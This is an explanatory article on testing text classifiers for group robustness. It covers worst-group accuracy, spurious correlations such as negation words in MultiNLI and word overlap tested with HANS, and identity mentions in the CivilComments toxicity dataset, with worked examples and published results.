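# MultiNLI, CivilComments and the Supreme Court corpus as tests of group robustness

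## How a model is tested group by group

A text classifier, such as a spam filter, is a program that reads a piece of text and picks one answer from a fixed list. Its usual score is average accuracy, the share of test examples it answers correctly. A classifier with a high average can still be wrong nearly every time on one kind of text. To detect such failures, researchers test group robustness by sorting the test examples into groups, scoring each group separately and reporting the lowest score.

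MultiNLI, CivilComments and SCOTUS are three English datasets used to test a classifier group by group. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. CivilComments contains comments from online forums, which the classifier marks as toxic or not toxic. SCOTUS contains opinions of the US Supreme Court, which the classifier sorts by area of law.

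### From a pretrained model to a classifier

Much of the work on these datasets starts from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its standard version has about 109 million adjustable numbers, called parameters. Google pretrained the model by giving it text from books and English Wikipedia with some words missing and adjusting the parameters until it filled the gaps well. The pretrained model is general-purpose, so to turn it into a classifier, researchers add a small output layer with one output per possible answer. They then continue adjusting the parameters on examples for which people have already supplied the correct answers, called labels. This second stage is called fine-tuning.

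Fine-tuning needs something to aim at. A loss function gives every example a number, which is large when the model puts a low probability on the correct label. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all n training examples as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here x is the text, y its label and f the model. Training the model by minimising this sum of losses is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Every example has the same weight in the sum, so a kind of text that makes up one per cent of the training data gets one per cent of the total weight.

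### Groups and the worst-group score

An attribute is a property of an example other than its label, such as whether a sentence contains the word "never". A group consists of the examples that share one label and one attribute value, written g = (y, a). With three labels and a yes-or-no attribute, MultiNLI has six groups. The accuracy within a group is the share of its examples that the model answers correctly, and worst-group accuracy is the smallest of these shares:

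$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g}\ \text{Acc}_g$$

Average accuracy is the sum of the group accuracies, each multiplied by that group's share of the test set, so a small group has little effect on it.

This way of dividing a dataset goes back to Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), who applied it to MultiNLI and two image datasets in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They also introduced group DRO, a method that trains on the loss of the worst group. They focus on worst-group accuracy because average accuracy cannot fall below it if the proportions of the groups change after testing, as long as the texts inside each group stay of the same kind. The new average is still a weighted mean of the group accuracies, and a weighted mean is never lower than its smallest term.

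Waterbirds, one of the image sets, shows how much average and worst-group accuracy can differ. Sagawa and her co-workers pasted photographs of water birds and land birds onto water and land backgrounds, with most birds on a matching background. With ordinary training, the model reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst group. It classified every training image correctly, so the training scores did not reveal the problem.

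In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, however, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) got 85.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds, rather than 60.0%, with ordinary training and the same type of network. They tried many settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. Anyone comparing two worst-group scores has to ask how each team picked its model.

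Researchers still define groups by pairs of label and attribute, as in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026). For text, most researchers used MultiNLI and CivilComments. *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto, 2024) added SCOTUS and was apparently the first paper to use all three together.

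### A misleading cue in an invented mailbox

Suppose a shop wants a classifier that separates complaints from all other messages. Angry customers often use exclamation marks, but so do customers who write "Thank you so much!" Mailbox A has 1,000 test messages, mixed in the same proportions as the training data. The classifier labels every message with an exclamation mark a complaint. For messages without one, it uses the words and classifies 95% correctly.

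| Mailbox A | With "!" | Without "!" |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 400 messages, 100% correct | 100 messages, 95% correct |
| Other | 40 messages, 0% correct | 460 messages, 95% correct |

It classifies 400 + 95 + 0 + 437 = 932 messages correctly, an average accuracy of 93.2%. Its worst-group accuracy is zero, because it labels every cheerful thank-you note a complaint. A classifier that ignores punctuation and gets 90% right in each of the four groups has an average and a worst-group accuracy of 90%. Selecting by average accuracy would therefore favor the classifier that relies on the exclamation mark.

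The link between exclamation marks and complaints is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but is no reason for the label. In statistics, "spurious" has a stricter meaning: a correlation without causation, due to chance or a third factor. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that rely on a causal definition. Researchers more often ask whether the correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a human would use it, or whether using it does harm. A common example is a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, so the background usually indicates the right animal, but it is misleading when a cow is photographed in a desert.

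Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) point out in *Out of Spuriousity* that a correlation of this sort in the data does harm only when a model relies on it. The careful classifier could have learned from the same mailbox, so why does ordinary training so often produce one that relies on the correlation?

Models rely on the cue partly because it can be easier to learn than the real thing. Holstege and co-workers show this with 1,000 simulated training points in which an attribute agreed with the label 90% of the time. One input carried the label clearly enough to solve the task alone. Another carried the attribute on a scale five times as large, and the remaining inputs were noise. Ordinary training produced a model that relied on the large-scale cue for the 90% of points where it matched the label and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. Memorising these did not help with new exceptions,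 so the model did badly on test data in which the attribute agreed with the label only half the time. When the researchers rescaled the inputs before training so that all varied equally, worst-group accuracy became nearly perfect, as long as there were fewer noise inputs than training points. Rescaling made the cue harder to use without changing its correlation with the label. This was a simple linear model on artificial data, but memorised exceptions would also explain the perfect training scores on Waterbirds.

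### The same score without a misleading cue

Mailbox B belongs to a shop where only 68 in 1,000 messages are complaints. Exclamation marks appear in exactly half of the complaints and half of the other messages, so they don't help predict the label. The classifier has learned to label every message "other".

| Mailbox B | With "!" | Without "!" |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 34 messages, 0% correct | 34 messages, 0% correct |
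| Other | 466 messages, 100% correct | 466 messages, 100% correct |

Average accuracy is 93.2% and worst-group accuracy is zero, both exactly as in Mailbox A. Yet the classifier pays no attention to exclamation marks. The whole failure comes from class imbalance, which means that one label is much more common than another, whatever the attribute. Other measures do tell the mailboxes apart:

| Measure | Mailbox A | Mailbox B |
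|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy (mean of the accuracies on each label) | 93.2% | 50% |
| Largest gap between two groups with the same label | 95 points | 0 points |

The last row is the most useful for detecting reliance on a cue because it holds the label fixed and changes only the attribute. It still does not prove reliance, since messages with exclamation marks might be harder to classify for another reason, such as sarcasm.

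*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses three numbers to describe a training set with two labels and a two-valued attribute, which separates label imbalance from the strength of the attribute as a cue. The first number is the share of positive labels. The other two give, for each label, how often the attribute points to that label. With "complaint" as the positive label, Mailbox A has 50%, 80% and 92%, so its labels are balanced and the cue is strong. Mailbox B has 6.8%, 50% and 50%.

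How each problem pushes the answer follows from Bayes' theorem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, split the input into core features, which really bear on the label, and attributes, and write the probability of a label as a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y,\, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

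The first factor is the legitimate evidence. The middle factor exceeds 1 when an attribute is more common with one label than in general, and the last factor is how common the label is. If we ignore the wording of a message and consider only the exclamation mark, the first factor drops out. In Mailbox A, the mark occurs in 80% of complaints and 44% of all messages, so the probability of a complaint is (0.80 / 0.44) × 0.5, or 91%. In Mailbox B, the middle factor is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so the probability stays at the overall complaint rate of 6.8%. Giving both labels equal weight in training would therefore address the problem in Mailbox B but do nothing in Mailbox A, where the labels are already equally common.

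Mailbox B is a realistic case. Marchenko and Somov (2026) warn in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* that on CivilComments, the lowest accuracy across label-and-attribute groups mostly reflects how often a model answers "toxic". They prefer to define groups by attribute alone and score each by balanced accuracy. On that measure, the classifier in Mailbox A gets 50% with exclamation marks and 95% without, while the one in Mailbox B gets 50% on both.

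### Rare attribute values, small samples and wrong labels

A group can also be weak because its attribute value is rare. Imagine a third mailbox with 500 complaints and 500 other messages, in which only ten of each contain an exclamation mark. The mark doesn't help predict the label, but the model has only twenty examples of messages with one to learn from. Yang and colleagues call this attribute imbalance and treat it separately from spurious correlation. In the extreme case, the attribute value never appears in the training data.

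Uneven group sizes do not always reduce accuracy. Pan and co-workers computed the theoretical result of 117,649 training mixes for an idealised model with four groups. An even mix gave a mean group accuracy of 92.1%, and a tenth of all the mixes reached at least 91.8%, including some that were far from even. A group's small size is a reason to check the model's accuracy on it, but does not by itself show that the accuracy is low.

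The gap in error between two groups also depends on the amount and quality of the data. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) divides this gap into bias, variance and noise. Variance is the part of the error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training set, and it can differ between groups because one has fewer examples. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the information it has. If one group is noisier, only additional information about each example can close that part of the gap.

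Wrong labels can do harm out of proportion to their number. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped training labels only in the minority groups of Waterbirds, which are the groups with few training examples. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 60%, the worst-group accuracy of one method designed to cope with wrong labels fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. The 60% setting is an extreme test, because most labels in those groups are then wrong and the model learns them.

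Some groups are also scarce in the test set. In the version of MultiNLI that *UNMASK* (2026) uses, the hardest group has 87 test examples, so one answer changes its accuracy by more than a percentage point. If a model's true accuracy on that group were 70%, chance alone could shift the measured accuracy by nearly ten points either way.

In real data these causes overlap, and one can produce another. Class imbalance, for example, can create spurious cues, as a calculation in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) shows. If a yes-or-no feature has nothing to do with the label, the probability that it has the same value in all n examples of a rare class is 2^(1−n), which is 1 in 512 for ten examples. Among 10,000 irrelevant features, about twenty would therefore look like perfect markers of the class in those ten examples. Examples from the common class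 help rule these features out, but not completely. Balancing the labels doesn't guarantee equal groups either. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), the model's internal representations of minority groups vary more than those of majority groups with the same label, which may widen the gap even when the classes are balanced.

Researchers disagree about what the standard datasets test. Yang and colleagues list MultiNLI under attribute imbalance alone, whereas *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists it as an example of spurious correlation. Neither description is complete, because negation words are rare in MultiNLI's sentences and also occur far more often with one answer than with the other two. Yang and colleagues list CivilComments under both attribute and class imbalance. The 2026 paper lists it only under class imbalance because some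 of the demographic groups have few comments, which in Yang's terms would be attribute imbalance.

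## MultiNLI: negation words and the answer "contradiction"

MultiNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) is a collection of 433,000 pairs of English sentences. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* as a test of how well a program captures what sentences mean. The first sentence of a pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if the premise leaves the matter open. These three pairs come from the collection:

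| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. | Entailment |
| I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. | Neutral |
| Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. | Contradiction |

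A lacto-vegetarian eats dairy products, but not necessarily because they love cheese, so the second pair is neutral. People can disagree about such cases. One person who checked the second pair chose entailment, and one who checked the third chose neutral.

### How workers wrote the sentences

Williams and colleagues took the premises from ten genres of text. Five supply the training data: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides. The other five appear only in the development and test data: the 9/11 Commission's report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction from Oxford University Press, and short pieces about linguistics from *Verbatim*. Some researchers group the examples by genre, but most group them by negation.

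A group of 387 paid online workers wrote the dataset's hypotheses, averaging more than 1,100 each. For each premise, a worker wrote three sentences: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. The box the worker typed a sentence in determined its label, so the three labels are almost equally common.

Four more workers labeled each development and test pair, and the label with at least three of the five votes became the official one. The official label differed from the writer's in 5.6% of these pairs, and in another 1.8% no label got three votes. The training pairs have only the writer's label.

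### Why contradictions contain more negation

A worker who has to write hundreds of false sentences will look for a shortcut, and the quickest is often to negate the premise. For example, the worker can turn "The committee approved the plan" into "The committee never approved the plan". True sentences and merely possible ones need other methods. Because the label depends on which box the worker fills in, each writing habit becomes attached to one label. The later votes do not undo this, since the checkers judged whether a label was right, not whether the wording was typical of it.

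In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues called the resulting patterns annotation artifacts and studied them in MultiNLI and SNLI, an older dataset whose workers wrote hypotheses in the same way about photo captions. For entailment, workers seem to have made the premise vaguer, for example by replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". For neutral, they added a cause, a purpose or a descriptive word, so "because" and "popular" are typical of neutral hypotheses in MultiNLI. For contradiction, they used "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing".

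Some of these habits may come from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines illustrated the task with two dogs running through a field, and the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment in SNLI. The sample contradiction, which placed the pets on a couch, contained no negation, so the workers probably started using negation on their own. Gururangan and colleagues inferred all this from the finished sentences and did not observe the workers writing them.

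To measure how well a hypothesis's wording predicts its label, they trained fastText, a simple text classifier, on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise there is no sound basis for choosing a label, so accuracy should be close to that of always choosing the most common one.

| Test data | Most common label | Hypothesis alone |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
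| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The leak in SNLI also appears with a more recent type of model. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained language model, which reached 61.6% accuracy from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% with both sentences. The words "nobody is" occurred 1,784 times in the SNLI training data, always in contradictions. SNLI's premises are photo captions, which usually mention people, so a hypothesis containing "nobody is" is nearly always false. MultiNLI's premises are more varied, which may be one reason why its labels are harder to predict from the hypotheses alone.

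These scores show that the hypotheses contain clues, but not that a model given both sentences relies on them. To test this more directly, Román Jaimes selected hypotheses with telltale word pairs and had a language model make small changes to their premises that changed the correct label. A classifier that uses only the hypothesis gives the same answer for both versions, so it can be right on only one. Before the retraining he proposes, ELECTRA-Small was right on both versions in 63.5% of cases. It therefore used the premise in most cases, but got at least one version wrong in more than a third.

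Gururangan and colleagues had approached the same problem by splitting the test data into an "easy" part, which fastText got right from the hypothesis alone, and a "hard" part, which it got wrong. On MultiNLI examples from the genres used for training, the best of three stronger models scored 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part. This split covers all cues in the hypothesis, but it does not identify the cue behind any particular error. Some of the hard examples may be difficult for other reasons, such as a doubtful label.

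Deleting the easy examples would not repair the dataset. If all contradictions containing "no" were removed, the word would appear only in entailments and neutral hypotheses, and a model could learn the opposite shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues also point out that artifacts do not make any single example incorrect. The problem is how often each cue appears with each label, so a test that scores each combination of cue and label separately is useful.

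### Six groups from four words

Sagawa and colleagues built such a test from one of the artifacts. They check whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A program can do this by matching strings, without anyone judging whether the sentence as a whole is negative.

The official test labels are not public, so the researchers could not use them to score groups. They pooled the official training and development data, removed pairs without a majority label and shuffled the rest. Half became training data, 20% validation data and 30% test data. Gee and colleagues list the size of every group, and the training counts are as follows:

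| Label | Without a listed word | With a listed word | Share with a listed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 | 16.3% |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 | 2.2% |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 | 2.9% |
| All | 191,504 | 14,671 | 7.1% |

Of the 14,671 hypotheses with a listed word, 11,158 are contradictions, or 76%. Among the others, the share is 57,498 out of 191,504, or 30%. The strength of the link can be expressed with pointwise mutual information, the measure that Gururangan and colleagues used to find the typical words of each label:

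$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{P(\text{word}, \text{label})}{P(\text{word})\,P(\text{label})}$$

The fraction equals 1 when word and label are unrelated. For the four words taken together and contradiction, it is 0.761 / 0.333, or about 2.3, so they occur together 2.3 times as often as they would by chance. (Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts before calculating, to keep rare words from dominating the ranking.)

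The negation words are strongly linked to "contradiction", but they are of limited use overall because 93% of the hypotheses contain none of them. A classifier that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds a listed word and "entailment" otherwise would be right on 11,158 + 67,376 training examples, or 38.1%, compared with 33.4% for always answering "entailment". The four words therefore explain only a small part of how well fastText could predict the label from the hypotheses.

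As in the invented mailbox example, average accuracy barely drops when a model relies on the cue. A model that labeled every hypothesis containing a listed word a contradiction, and classified every other example correctly, would get 3,513 examples wrong. Its average accuracy would still be 98.3%, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

### How ordinarily trained models score

Real models do much better than that on the worst group, but their accuracy there is still far below their average. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues' BERT model reached an average test accuracy of 82.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 65.7%, even though it classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group correctly. They trained it for 20 passes through the data, but stopping after three gave similar test scores of 82.8% and 66.0%. Gee and colleagues got 82.6% and 64.1%, averaged over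 five runs of the same type of model.

The weakest group is usually neutral hypotheses with negation. In *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022) report 72.0% accuracy for this group and 84.9% on average, again with BERT and ordinary training. Their result is not directly comparable with the other two because they used a longer list of negation words and the full official training set, which is almost twice as large.

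Gee and colleagues' work helps to locate the difficulty. They removed one label at a time and trained BERT to choose between the remaining two:

| Labels to choose between | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction and entailment | 92.5% | 85.2% |
| Entailment and neutral | 87.7% | 84.5% |
| Contradiction and neutral | 86.7% | 67.8% |

The averages in the last two rows are within a point of each other, so telling contradiction from neutral is not much harder in general. But only this distinction has a group with very poor performance. Entailments with negation are even rarer than neutral hypotheses with negation, yet performance on them is much better.

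The scores fit a model that tends to predict contradiction when the hypothesis has a negation word and the premise does not settle the matter. In an entailment pair, the premise supports the hypothesis and can outweigh the negation word, but in a neutral pair it provides no such support. A model that always answered "contradiction" when it saw "never" would fail on both of these groups. Relying on negation words helps in ordinary training, where three out of four hypotheses with a listed word are contradictions.

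Another possible explanation is that sentences with negation are simply harder to understand. The accuracies in all six groups make this less likely. Chen and colleagues give them for Just Train Twice, a method that trains a second model with extra weight on the examples that the first one got wrong. It had already raised accuracy on neutral hypotheses with negation from 72.0% to 75.5%, so ordinary training probably leaves a clearer pattern than this one:

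| Label | Without negation | With negation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 82.8% | 91.9% | +9.1 points |
| Entailment | 82.6% | 79.5% | −3.1 points |
| Neutral | 81.2% | 75.5% | −5.7 points |

With negation words present, accuracy rises by nine points for contradiction and falls for entailment and neutral. Relying on those words to predict "contradiction" would produce this pattern, whereas accuracy should fall for all three labels if negation only made sentences harder. Part of the rise could have another cause, since a contradiction made by inserting "never" into the premise may be easy to recognise from reading both sentences.

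Contradictions without negation do not stand out as a weak group in this table, although Sagawa and colleagues had given them as an example of a group on which a model that learned the cue would do badly. The absence of a listed word lowers the share of contradictions only from 33% to 30%, so a model gains little by treating that absence as a sign of another label.

Wrong labels may account for some of the remaining errors. About 95% of the pooled examples come from the official training data, so most labels in Sagawa and colleagues' test set each reflect one worker's judgement. In the pairs that other workers checked, the majority did not confirm the writer's label in 7.4% of cases. Small groups are especially vulnerable to such mistakes. If 2% of the 11,158 contradictions with negation had been mislabelled as neutral, they would make up about a tenth of the neutral group with negation.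 The test would then count a model's correct answer of "contradiction" for those pairs as an error.

Chen and colleagues found mistakes of this kind. In one training pair, the premise says that, according to Larry Gentilello, no promising treatments exist, and the hypothesis says he asserted that effective treatments already exist. The official label is entailment, but the model predicted contradiction. They read 100 MultiNLI examples that their method had flagged as outliers and found 10 wrong labels, compared with four among 100 examples it had not flagged.

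Sampling error is smaller here than in some other versions of the dataset. The test set has 1,148 neutral hypotheses with negation, so an accuracy of 64% is uncertain by about three points either way, far less than the 18-point gap between average and worst-group accuracy.

### Is the link with negation spurious?

Negation changes the meaning of a sentence, so it may seem odd to call its link with contradiction spurious. Consider the hypothesis "The museum never opens on Sundays" with three different premises:

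| Premise | Label | Label if "never" is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opens every Sunday. | Contradiction | Entailment |
| The museum is closed every Sunday. | Entailment | Contradiction |
| The museum opens at ten on Mondays. | Neutral | Neutral |

Deleting only "never" reverses the first two labels, so a model that ignored the word would get both wrong. But the word does not determine the label, since the same hypothesis has a different label in each row.

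In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) use this distinction to object to the usual terminology. Some features, such as the punctuation in a review, are irrelevant to the label, so a good model should give the same answer whatever their value. Negation is different because even an ideal reader has to use it, but its effect depends on the context. It is therefore necessary for the right answer but not sufficient. They make this precise with two probabilities from the study of causation. Roughly, the probability of necessity is the chance that removing the feature from an example with both the feature and the label would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. Both probabilities are low for punctuation, while only the probability of necessity is high for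 negation.

Part of the disagreement is about what "spurious" means. Eisenstein (2022) separates two ideas in *Informativeness and Invariance*. The first is that no single feature should predict the label by itself. He quotes a 2021 paper in which Gardner and colleagues take this view, arguing that in language understanding "all simple correlations between input features and output labels are spurious". The second, causal idea is that a model should be invariant to a spurious feature, meaning that changing the feature should not change the model's answer.

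MultiNLI has a spurious correlation by the first standard, because a listed word raises the probability of contradiction from 33% to 76%. Negation is not a spurious feature by the second standard, because changing it often changes the correct label. The first standard is very strict when applied to ordinary language, since it would also count the link between "awful" and negative film reviews as spurious. It makes more sense as a requirement for a dataset meant to test how well models compare two sentences, because a hypothesis alone should not reveal how it relates to an unseen premise.

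The group test is still valid despite this objection, because it does not reward a model for ignoring negation. In each of the three groups with negation, the model has to combine the negation word with the premise to be reliably right. It loses accuracy if it either treats the word as sufficient or overlooks it. The spurious step is to infer that a hypothesis is probably a contradiction because it contains "never". That inference works because of how the workers wrote, and the figure of 76% could be quite different for sentences collected in another way.

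The objection does matter for attempts to fix the problem, because removing all trace of negation from a model's internal representations would be the wrong goal, although removing punctuation might be fine. Joshi and colleagues use this distinction to explain why models can still encode a supposedly spurious feature after training meant to stop them from relying on it. If the task requires the feature, successful training should leave it in place.

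### What the four words miss

The word list covers only a small part of English negation. Williams and colleagues used a grammatical parser to look for negation more generally and found it in 31% of the development pairs, apparently counting premises as well as hypotheses. Of those pairs, 48% were labeled contradiction. The examples containing the four words are thus a small set with an unusually strong link to contradiction.

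The contradiction in the table at the start of this section, "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later", contains none of the four words, so it is counted as having no negation. So is a neutral hypothesis from the same collection, which says that 8 million dollars was "still not enough to solve the problem". If a model also tends to predict contradiction when a hypothesis contains "not", the resulting errors lower its score on the neutral group counted as having no negation. The gap between the two neutral groups then understates how much the model relies on negation as a whole.

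The rule can also err in the other direction. "There is no doubt that the hotel is open" asserts that the hotel is open, but because it contains "no", a string match puts it in the same group as "The hotel is never open".

Chen and colleagues extended the list to 17 entries, including "not", "none", "neither", "unable", "refused" and "failed". Their counts imply that it matches about 18% of the training hypotheses, compared with 7% for the four words. The longer list also contains "yet" and "only", which often have nothing to do with denying the premise. A search for "not" as a separate word still misses "didn't" unless the program first splits the contraction.

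### Grouping by word overlap

MultiNLI can be divided by the word overlap between premise and hypothesis as well as by negation. Workers often produced an entailment by reusing the words of the premise, so high overlap suggests entailment. Because this cue involves both sentences, a test based on the hypothesis alone cannot detect it.

Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022) formed groups by word overlap in *AGRO*, a paper about finding weak groups automatically. They counted the distinct words that the two sentences share, divided by the length of the hypothesis, and treated a result above 0.9 as high overlap. After ordinary training, DeBERTa, a newer model than BERT, had an average accuracy of 87.0%. Its accuracy was 75.8% on the worst group defined by negation, but only 45.5% on the worst group defined by overlap. Testing only the usual six groups would have missed this larger weakness.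 Group DRO with the negation groups did not help, and accuracy on the overlap group was 43.1%.

Researchers can also test for this cue by writing new examples in which it fails. McCoy and colleagues did so in 2019 with HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from grammatical templates. One pair has the premise "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and the hypothesis "The manager saw the tourists". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the actors, not the manager, saw the tourists. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

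In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Tu, Lalwani and colleagues trained several models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but about ten times as much pretraining text.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-Base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-Large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
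| RoBERTa-Base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

The improvement is much larger on HANS than on MultiNLI. Tu and colleagues found that the models still depended on counterexamples in the training data, and had not learned enough grammar from pretraining alone to avoid relying on the cue. MultiNLI has 727 training pairs, fewer than one in 500, in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. When the researchers removed non-entailed pairs, starting with those with the highest overlap, most of the pretrained models soon fell to near chance on HANS. Removing equally many random examples did not cause this drop.

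The models also learned slowly from these counterexamples. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. An earlier BERT model, trained for less time, scored only 53.8% on HANS. A team that stops training when average accuracy levels off may therefore stop too early for the rare cases.

HANS has an advantage over the negation groups as evidence that models rely on a shortcut. When Tu and colleagues trained models on some of the HANS examples, all the models quickly reached 100% on the rest. The models can therefore learn to handle these sentences, so a low score after training on MultiNLI reflects what they learned from MultiNLI. However, HANS sentences are built from templates and are much more uniform than sentences people write. The overlap groups of Paranjape and colleagues consist of real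 MultiNLI pairs, but some of those pairs may be hard or wrongly labelled.

The same data may contain other cues. Paranjape and colleagues showed people examples from weak groups their method had found and asked them to edit the sentences so that the model's answer would change. In one group, the edits centred on neutral hypotheses with words such as "all", "only" and "solely", and in another, on contradictions in which the two sentences contained opposites, such as "before" and "after". The standard six groups don't separate out either pattern.

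## CivilComments: mentions of identity and the answer "toxic"

CivilComments is an archive of about two million comments that readers posted on news sites from 2015 to 2017. The task is to classify each comment as toxic or not, and the potentially misleading cue is a mention of a group of people, such as Muslims or gay men. Comments that mention certain groups are toxic more often than other comments, partly because people attack those groups online, so a model can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. This cue arose in ordinary readers' discussions, whereas the cue in MultiNLI arose because paid workers had a quick way of writing false sentences.

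### A platform that made readers rate each other

Civil Comments was a plugin that ran the comment sections of news sites. Anyone who wanted to post first had to judge other readers' comments and then say whether their own was civil. Nieman Lab reported that the software asked two questions about each comment so that readers would separate their opinion of its content from their opinion of its tone. According to Coral's guide to the platform, *Civil Comments*, readers judged each comment before it reached the moderators.

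The comments come from about 50 English-language sites, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Editors at one client, the National Catholic Reporter, told readers that the plugin had worked better than any other system available to the paper but was about to shut down. The plugin closed in December 2017, and the company released its archive for research. Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools, had crowd workers rate the comments, which it used in a public machine-learning competition, according to the website of its toxicity scorer, Perspective API.

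The peer review probably kept some abuse off the sites, so a model's score on CivilComments may not predict its performance on forums without such a filter.

### From votes to labels

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) describe the rating procedure in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". A comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation.

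Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023) report in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* that each comment went to ten raters, and some went to more than a hundred. The published value is the fraction of raters who found the comment toxic. Duchêne and colleagues label a comment toxic if this fraction is above 0.5, so a comment with ten raters needs at least six toxic votes. The resulting yes-or-no label doesn't show how close the vote was.

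A panel of ten can easily land on the wrong side of the line. Suppose 40% of all potential raters would call a comment toxic, so that its label should be "non-toxic". The probability that at least six of ten randomly chosen raters call it toxic is still about one in six:

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.4^{k}\,0.6^{10-k} \approx 0.17$$

Raters also marked which identities a comment refers to, choosing from a list of genders, sexual orientations, religions, ethnicities and disabilities. They could mark "same-sex marriage" as a reference to homosexuality, which a string match like the one for MultiNLI's negation words would miss. They did this for only about 450,000 comments. Jigsaw used a model to preselect some of these so that raters would see identities often, so such mentions are more common in this part of the data than on the news sites.

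Overall, 8.0% of comments are toxic. The share is 28.4% for comments that mention homosexuality, 22.8% for heterosexuality, 15.0% for men and 13.7% for women. The high figure for heterosexuality suggests that attacks on minorities are only part of the cause. Debates about sexuality may become heated whichever orientation people mention. Most toxic comments are insults, and fewer than one in ten attack someone's identity.

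### Harmless sentences with high toxicity scores

Concern about identity mentions predates CivilComments. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) reported that early toxicity models gave unreasonably high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". These models were convolutional neural networks, an older design than BERT, trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

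In that data, "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments in the researchers' test set were toxic. If the training data had the same proportion, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic ((3 / 0.5) × 9.6%). At that rate, a model with no other information about a comment would be most accurate if it answered "toxic" whenever the word appeared.

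To separate the effect of the word from that of the rest of the comment, Dixon and co-workers wrote sentence templates and inserted dozens of identity terms into each. One harmless template introduces the speaker as a person of the given identity and invites questions, while a toxic one declares hatred of everyone with that identity. The resulting 77,000 sentences are half toxic and half harmless. Because the correct label never depends on the term, the model's error rates should not depend on it either. One of their metrics adds up the departures from this ideal:

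$$\sum_{t}\,\big|\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t\big|$$

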